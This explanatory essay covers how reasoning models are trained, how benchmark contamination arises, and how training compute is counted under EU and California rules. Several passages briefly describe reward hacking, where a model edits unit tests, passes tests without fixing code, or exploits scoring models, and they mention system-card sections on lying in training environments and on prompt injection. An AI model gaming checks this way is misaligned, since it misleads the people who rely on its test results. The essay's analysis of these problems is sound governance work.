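# Disclosing training compute, benchmark contamination and reward hacking when reasoning models are released

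## Reasoning models and the documents released with them

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A developer that releases one usually publishes a system card, or model card, which describes the model's training, tests and safeguards. Much of the card consists of test results, and how far a reader should trust them depends partly on facts about the training. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in the training data. Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend, such as altering the tests instead of solving the problem. Whether developers should have to disclose these facts when they release a model, in what form and to whom, is an open question in AI governance.

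### How a reasoning model is made

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described the whole training process for one of its models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or work through them before answering.

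Next, in fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with the responses it wants and trains the model to reproduce those responses. For DeepSeek-R1, the first such set contained a few thousand examples of long reasoning in a readable, conversational style. A later set contained about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can alternate. DeepSeek fine-tuned on the first set, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the larger set and ran reinforcement learning again. It also trained a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

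Reasoning models acquire their distinctive behavior in a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks, and a program rewards each attempt that passes an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with a known one. For a programming task, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that call the new code and compare the result with the expected one. The usual rule, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out formally, gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

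This stage requires only tasks whose answers a program can check, so nobody has to write worked solutions. DeepSeek gathered 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, and further sets of science and logic questions. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

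### One problem through one training step

DeepSeek printed the following problem among its fine-tuning examples, and it has just the form that reinforcement learning needs. Take n positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that add up to 17. Let Sₙ be the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²).

For exactly one positive integer n, Sₙ is itself an integer. Find that n.

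Each square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle. Laid end to end, these sides form a path that runs 17 units across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² units up. The shortest such path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(17² + n⁴). If this equals an integer m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, and the only factors that work are 1 and 289. So m = 145, n² = 144 and n = 12. The training set needs to store only the question and the number 12.

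*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) divides a training step into four phases: rollout generation, reward evaluation, policy update and weight synchronization. (The "policy" is the model being trained, and the "weights" are its parameters.) Suppose the problem comes up in a step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Each step took 32 questions and generated 16 rollouts for each, 512 in all. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the 16 attempts differ. One may use the geometric argument above, another may use calculus, and a third may make an algebra mistake and get a different number. Each attempt is supposed to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program can read it.

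The program then compares each boxed answer with 12. Say that four of the sixteen match. Those four rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, converts the rewards into "advantages" by comparing each rollout with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (This leaves out DeepSeek's additional reward for correct formatting.) If all sixteen had been right, or all sixteen wrong, every reward would have equaled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the developers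 of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, discarded prompts that the model already solved too often.

In the update phase, the training program changes the parameters to make the tokens of the four successful rollouts more probable and those of the twelve failures less probable. To keep the change small, the formula caps how much a single update can gain by shifting any token's probability and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. The system then copies the new parameters to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step starts with different questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

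The check covers only the final answer, so a rollout that reached 12 through two mistakes that cancelled out would get the same +1.73 as a correct derivation.

### Benchmarks and test-time compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks DeepSeek used, consists of problems with numerical answers from an American high-school mathematics competition. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and SWE-bench Verified contains software engineering problems from real projects. The main result is normally the percentage of tasks solved. Because a model's output varies between attempts, DeepSeek ran every AIME question 64 times and averaged the results, a measure called pass@1.

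A score also depends on test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering, for example on longer reasoning or repeated attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on AIME 2024 when each attempt counted separately. When the evaluators took the most common answer from several attempts instead, the figure was 86.7%. The training was identical in both cases, so a reader comparing two models needs to know how many attempts each one had, and how long each attempt could run. (DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens.)

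Developers measure computation, both in training and at test time, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model can take 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, is over 200 pages long. It covers seven areas: whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how well it finds and exploits security flaws, how it handles harmful requests, how it behaves as an agent carrying out long tasks with software tools, its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers and users intend), its possible welfare, and its capabilities. The long capabilities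 chapter contains the benchmark scores for coding, mathematics, science and office work.

The card's description of how Anthropic trained the model takes up less than a page. It lists the kinds of data used (public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models), mentions deduplication and filtering, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The alignment chapter also reviews training data, with a section on reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which the model attempts its tasks.

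OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a similar range of safety tests. Its training section has three short paragraphs, one of which explains that the company's reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to think before they answer. The card is a web page that opens with a change log. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Scores can change in this way, so anyone who cites one from a card should give the date they read it.

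### What reinforcement learning changes

Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into running the model, because it must generate its own training text (the rollouts) token by token before each update, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists. According to Morrison and colleagues, the rollouts for Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the processors that performed the updates were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for rollouts. Post-training covers everything after the base model. In the post-training stages specific to the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters, generation took 87% of the energy. Those stages used about 98 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,515 for the base model. The balance will differ for a developer that runs reinforcement learning for longer, and a single compute figure means little unless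 the reader knows whether the counting rules include rollouts.

Reinforcement learning also changes how contamination arises. A pretraining set can pick up test questions by accident from web pages, but for reinforcement learning the developer chooses the tasks, and often chooses ones much like those in the benchmarks. DeepSeek trained and tested on competition mathematics, and it also trained on bug fixes from real projects and tested on SWE-bench Verified. This is not improper, since practice is how one gets good at such problems, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned a kind of problem or has trained on that exact problem. In mathematics, DeepSeek guarded against this by taking its training problems only from competitions held before 2023 and testing on some held in 2024. Some tests come from the same data as the training examples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System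 Card* (2026) reports two such tests of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and notes that they therefore do not measure how the model copes with new attacks.

The third change follows from the reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever passes the check, and checks are sometimes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) distinguishes false negatives, where the checking program rejects a right answer, from false positives, where it accepts a wrong one. False positives are more insidious because the update makes a bad solution more likely. When the answer is a boxed number, they are mostly limited to lucky guesses. Programming tasks allow more of them, since code can pass the particular tests without fixing the fault, and a model with access to the files may be able to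 edit the tests. Where no exact check exists, as with creative writing, developers often use a second model to score the output, but that model also has weaknesses that can be exploited. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use such scoring models for its reasoning tasks. Benchmarks often use the same kind of automatic check as training, so a model that has learned to game checks can also get higher benchmark scores.

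### Who receives a disclosure, and who checks it

A developer can disclose a fact to some people and withhold it from others. The public, which includes journalists, academic researchers and the developer's competitors, sees only what the developer publishes. Companies that build products on the model can receive further documentation under contract, which they need to judge whether a score on a coding benchmark predicts how well the model will work on their own code. Regulators can receive confidential filings and compare them across developers. A developer can also let outside auditors examine material that it will not hand over, such as training logs or unreleased versions of the model, and report their conclusions. For instance, a developer could give a regulator the exact number of training operations, let an auditor inspect the records behind it, and publish only a range.

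A company can also disclose a result that no one else has verified. Anthropic notes that it ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house, while external testers examined the model in some areas. Readers have only the company's word for the in-house results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies reveal, separates three things that people tend to lump together as "transparency": whether a company describes its evaluation methods, whether it gives enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the result, and whether it lets third parties test the model before release.

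Outsiders need different materials to check different facts. With only the released model, they can rerun a benchmark and read the model's attempts for signs of cheating. Confirming a compute figure requires the developer's records of its hardware and training runs, and measuring how often the model cheated during training requires the rollouts. Searching directly for test questions requires the training data. Anyone can do this for Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute released the data for every stage, along with the code, intermediate versions of the model and training logs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). When a developer keeps its data private, only its own staff and any auditor it lets in can search it.

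## How training compute is counted for a reasoning model

To state a model's training compute, a developer needs a way to estimate operations and a rule about which ones to count. The European Union has published both. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the counting method. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

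The European Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines since July 2025. Its download page still offered the text of 18 July 2025 in May 2026, and the Swedish version of the page listed the same documents in late August. An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but it left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these are probably a mistake, since the update describes the same technical criterion as the 2025 text.

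### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of processors, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, and U is utilization, the average share of that peak the processors reached. The Commission gives the example of a language model whose developer reported 370,000 processor-hours on H100 chips. Using a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, it calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35% utilization, the result would be about 4.6 × 10²³. Utilization is especially hard to guess for reinforcement learning because processors spend long periods waiting for rollouts. A developer that applied its pretraining utilization to this stage would overestimate the compute used.

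The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the processor multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, which traces the prediction error back through the model, the processor does four more. It does one multiplication and one addition to find how the parameter should change, and another of each to pass the error back to the previous layer. Generating text takes only forward passes, so each token of a rollout takes about 2 × P operations to write and 6 × P to train on.

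The Commission offers this formula as an approximation for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. DeepSeek-R1 is not dense, and only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. It makes sense to count only the active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic. With 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, the formula then gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above it. For models of this kind, developers can use a more general version of the formula in the annex, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

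The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the same text. Its share of the total is small for short texts but grows with length, and it can be noticeable in rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens.

The two methods often give different totals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research center, compared them on 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. It recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A large gap between the two would also be a reason to check for undercounting. The Commission did not adopt this approach. Developers may use either formula or a different method, as long as they count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training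 in a low-precision format does not reduce the total even though it may be faster and cheaper.

### What the annex includes and leaves out

The guidelines contain a narrow definition of training compute and a broad one. The narrow definition covers only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. It applies to models without systemic risk, for instance when a developer checks its model against 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. The developer must use the broad definition to find out whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. This definition covers cumulative compute, which generally means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

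The cumulative total includes the compute for all parameter updates, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also includes the forward passes that generated synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded data count as well. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to get those ten. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, it adds the compute that went into the original weights.

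Developers may leave out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) because these diagnose the model without improving it. They may also leave out failed experiments and exploratory research that helped only by teaching the staff something. Training a reward model, which scores the main model's output, does not count. Training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains a second model on the parent's output, does not count either. Developers also need not count generating publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. They may exclude recomputing activations, which saves memory by repeating part of the forward pass instead of storing its results.

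The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise numbers can be hard to get, particularly before training has finished. The margin is wide for a threshold, since the true value behind a reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ could be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵.

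### A worked example

Suppose a dense model with 10¹¹ parameters is pretrained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. During reinforcement learning, it generates rollouts totaling 4 × 10¹² tokens. The developer trains it on 10¹² of those tokens and discards the rest, such as those from groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
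| Pretraining | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 6 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating all rollouts | 4 × 10¹² | 2 | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the retained rollouts | 10¹² | 6 | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | 10.4 × 10²⁴ |

The hardware formula can confirm the largest entry. Ten thousand H100 processors running for 21 days at 50% utilization also perform about 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

The total, 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer leaves out the discarded rollouts and counts only the retained quarter, generation adds only 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total falls to 9.8 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. Smaller choices also matter when the total is this close. If the developer's algorithm uses a reference copy of the model, as DeepSeek's does, and the copy needs one forward pass over the retained rollouts, that pass adds another 0.2 × 10²⁴. The lower total is then exactly 10²⁵, which is still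 not "greater than" the threshold.

The two totals differ by only about 6%, far less than the permitted error of 30%. Read literally, the rule would let a developer report 9.8 × 10²⁴ while believing the true figure to be 1.04 × 10²⁵. That would be hard to defend, because the Commission introduced the margin for uncertain measurements and this developer knows its token counts. A developer that notifies the Commission must round the figure to two significant digits, so 1.04 × 10²⁵ becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵. A regulator who saw only that number could not tell which rollouts it included, so the accompanying description of the method would be more informative.

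The developer might not foresee, when it starts training, that the model will reach the threshold. The Commission expects an estimate before the main pretraining run and asks developers whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor their compute from then on. In the example, pretraining ends 10²⁴ operations below the threshold, and reinforcement learning uses up that margin.

### Are rollouts synthetic data?

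The result depends on treating rollouts, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, as synthetic data. This is an interpretation, since the annex does not mention rollouts. The annex counts every parameter update, including those made during reinforcement learning, but exempts the training of reward models. A developer has to work out how to count the compute used to generate rollouts from the general rule and the passage on synthetic data.

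There is a good case for including rollouts, because they are text that a model wrote and a developer then trained on, and they are rarely public. The Commission's reason for counting all 100 samples also fits reinforcement learning well, because a developer has to generate the attempts to find out which problems the model solves only some of the time. The annex exempts failed experiments in synthetic data generation, and a developer might argue that discarded rollouts resemble them. But the exemption covers work that improves a model only through lessons learned by people, whereas discarding uninformative rollouts is a routine part of a successful training run.

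Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They would count any computation that creates training inputs dependent on the model's current state, because such inputs would be much less useful for training a different model. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation. In the worked example, generation accounts for a little over half of the compute in reinforcement learning, so excluding it would leave out a smaller share, but the same reasoning applies.

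Their test differs from the annex in some cases. In preference training, a developer collects answers, has another model rate them and then trains on pairs of better and worse ones. Erben and colleagues regard the stored answers as reusable data and would leave out the compute used to generate them. Under the annex, that compute counts unless the data are public. The public-data exemption also has an odd effect on reinforcement learning. If the developer in the worked example published all its rollouts and regarded them as synthetic data, it could leave out the whole 0.8 × 10²⁴ and report 9.6 × 10²⁴.

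### The objection to tracking synthetic data

Industry had objected to this part of the rules before the Commission adopted them. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of general-purpose models, had put its plans out for comment in April 2025 in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, one of the responses, is in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. It is an industry position paper that is unsigned and names no company or association as its author, so the objection cannot be attributed more precisely.

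The paper calls for the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argues that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mixture, so the compute spent on generating data is not directly connected to the data the model learns from. It also argues that isolating the compute behind the portions that are included is technically infeasible.

The Commission kept the requirement, but the final wording removes much of the difficulty. Because discarded samples count, a developer doesn't have to work out what was kept and needs only the number of tokens generated and the size of the model that generated them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, add that developers should be allowed to use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. For instance, a company that buys synthetic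 text from another company's closed model can estimate the compute from the market price of computing. They compare this to financial accounting, where firms routinely estimate the fair value of assets. They would also require an itemized report that an auditor could check.

The objection is even weaker for rollouts. The model generates them during its own training run, on machines the developer set up for that purpose, and the developer has to record how each attempt scored to train on it. The objection is stronger for datasets that a company generates once and uses for years. If five models train on the same private dataset, the annex appears to require the developer to count all the compute used to generate it toward each model, and has no rule for dividing that compute among them. Records for older data may also be missing.

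### A small model distilled from a large one

Suppose the developer in the worked example also wants a small, cheap reasoning model. It starts with an 8-billion-parameter model that it pretrained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The large model then generates 800,000 solutions averaging 10,000 tokens each, a total of 8 × 10⁹ tokens, and the developer trains the small model on them once.

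The large model's solutions are private synthetic data, so the developer counts the forward passes that generated them, which come to 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the small model on these solutions takes another 0.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both amounts are negligible next to pretraining, so the small model's total stays at about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7% of the systemic-risk threshold. The developer does not count the 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model, even though most of the small model's reasoning skill may come from that model.

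Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, reads the guidelines differently and counts the original model's compute toward a distilled or quantized version. This makes sense for quantized models, which keep the original's weights but store them with fewer digits. A distilled model has its own weights, however, and the annex expressly exempts the training of the parent. The commentary's reading has some support elsewhere in the guidelines, where the Commission defines "model" broadly and treats whatever a developer does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that distills its own model could therefore face an argument that the small model and the large one are legally the same. The specific exemption seems the better guide to the compute figure, but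 the Commission could settle the question by adding an example to the guidelines.

Casper and colleagues would count the parent's training, which would put the small model at 1.11 × 10²⁵. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's reasoning ability. They argue that if regulators exempt parent models, companies will have a reason to move as much computation as possible into those models.

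### Reinforcement learning on another firm's model

Suppose firm A pretrains the model from the worked example and releases its weights, and firm B independently runs the reinforcement learning. Firm A has used 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Firm B takes on a provider's duties only if its modification significantly changes the model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Firm B used 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.6 × 10²⁴ if it counts only parameter updates. Both figures are below a third of firm A's compute, which is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

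The finished model is identical to the one in the worked example. The presumption of systemic risk applied when a single firm made the model, but it applies to neither firm when two independent firms make it. The Commission can still designate a model on other grounds. When the Commission set the one-third test, it expected few modifications to meet the threshold and described the test as mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement learning could lead more modifications to meet it fairly soon, since firm B would reach one-third if it did a little more than twice as much reinforcement learning.

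Firm B's position also depends on what firm A discloses. If firm B neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, for any other general-purpose model. Firm B has used at least 18 times the lower figure, so under that threshold it would become a provider merely because firm A kept its compute figure private. This worry is realistic because developers usually state a model's parameter count, but the number of training tokens is harder to find, as FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute for information infrastructure, noted in its reply to the consultation. Without the token count, firm B cannot use the 6 × P × D formula.

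A firm that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own modification and the new training data, according to the European Commission's FAQ. If the original model already had systemic risk, however, the modified one inherits that status and the duties to assess and reduce the risks. The unsigned industry paper had opposed a proposal in the consultation draft that could have counted a modified model as having systemic risk if the base model's compute and the modification's compute together passed 10²⁵. A small company could then have become responsible for a systemic-risk model after a tiny change to someone else's, which might have discouraged it from making minor safety improvements. The one-third test protects small modifiers from this, but it also exempts firm B's model.

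### California's rule and a stricter proposal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is much shorter than the EU annex. Developers count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that they apply to an earlier model. The law names reinforcement learning, which the annex does not, and counts both integer and floating-point operations. But the definition does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples, distillation or margins of error.

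If the worked example used ten times as many tokens at every stage, the same dispute would arise at California's threshold. The total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶ with all rollouts and 9.8 × 10²⁵ without the discarded ones. Computing for reinforcement learning would naturally include generating the rollouts, because the method cannot run without them, but the law's wording leaves room for argument. The law is clearer about firm B. It has no one-third test, and on its plain wording firm B would add its reinforcement learning compute to that of the original run and arrive at the same total as a single developer. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider how easily outsiders could verify whether a model is covered. The law firm Orrick points out in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that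 the thresholds are not guaranteed to keep up with changes in training techniques.

Casper and colleagues would count more compute than either government does. They think a developer should count all the compute it uses to create a model, including compute for work that turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose the developer in the worked example ran the reinforcement learning three times with different settings and released the best result. Counting all three runs gives 1.32 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the annex, the developer could argue for excluding the two rejected versions as experiments that only taught its staff which settings worked. Casper and colleagues note that 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving out such discarded branches, and they regard this as a loophole.

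Casper and colleagues also propose two exemptions. Developers would not count work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided that it does not also make the model more capable. The EU annex has no such exemption for training, because it counts every parameter update. Developers would also leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that they obtained free from others, partly because the amount is often impossible to find out. Firm B would then count only its own 1.4 × 10²⁴, far less than under California's rule. To stop companies from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. Companies that formally work together on a model would count as one developer.

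Their broader concern is that companies will shift work to wherever the rules do not count it. Data written by people are expensive but take no computation, so a developer could stay under a compute threshold by hiring more writers instead of generating synthetic data, which are cheap but take a lot of computation. They therefore want regulators to set separate thresholds for compute and money, and to apply the rules to any model that reaches either one.

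## What a training-compute figure shows and what it misses

All these counting rules assume that regulators can learn something useful about a model from its compute total. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend that assumption in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, which is separate from the similarly titled study for the Commission's research center. They argue that training compute is currently the best metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, for four main reasons: it correlates with capability and risk; developers can measure it cheaply; they know the figure before release and can estimate it before training starts; and outsiders, such as the companies that rent out processors, can verify it without learning trade secrets. Heim and Koessler add that developers can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because doing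 so generally produces a weaker model, and that compute tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies.

### From compute to capability to risk

The correlation between training compute and risk depends on several steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, along regular curves called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues goals its developers did not intend. More people also come to rely on it, so its failures can do more harm.

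*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Its evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters score below the best model under that size. Hooker attributes these results to cleaner data and better training methods.

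These comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts rather than compute. By the 6 × P × D formula, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it trains on about 22 times as many tokens. Some of the small models' success may therefore come from the extra compute used to train them on more data. This objection does not apply to Hooker's other point, which is about harm. She notes that larger models produce more toxic text and memorize more private information, but that both problems already appear far below 10²⁵ FLOP, and that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

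Reasoning models put more strain on the argument than Hooker's examples do. OpenAI recently proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

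| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, so a limit on loss would have blocked it before o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The table does not give compute totals, but scaling laws link compute to capability through loss, and reinforcement learning raises capability with little change in loss.

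A training-compute total can miss large gains made after pretraining, even if it includes reinforcement learning compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because the scaling laws describe pretraining and partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. But they also report that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which weakens their case. If a step adds 1% to the compute and has the effect of a fivefold increase, the total will hardly reflect that effect whether or not the step is counted.

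Progress also sped up at about the time this kind of training spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

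Compute and capability moved in opposite directions for a while. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by an Epoch estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in October 2025. The article attributes this to a shortage of processors and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's loss figures fit a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. Compute and capability are therefore correlated over the long run and across large differences in compute, but compute is a poor guide to which of two frontier models is stronger.

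### Algorithmic progress

The same amount of training compute also produces more capable models each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held steady, a level of capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

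Heim and Koessler acknowledge the problem but expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, regulators would have to adjust often. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so on these two estimates algorithms contribute more to progress than additional compute. Kaplan likewise writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better algorithms also make the largest training runs more productive, so a developer with more compute and the same methods should still be ahead. Compute is therefore more useful for comparing models from the same period than for setting a permanent threshold.

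### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan did not say which models were under 10²⁶, so the strongest may well have used more.

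A threshold of 10²⁶, the one in California's law, can therefore miss frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish drew this conclusion himself, saying that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This also implies that a good number of Claude models fall between the two thresholds, where the EU's threshold would still cover them.

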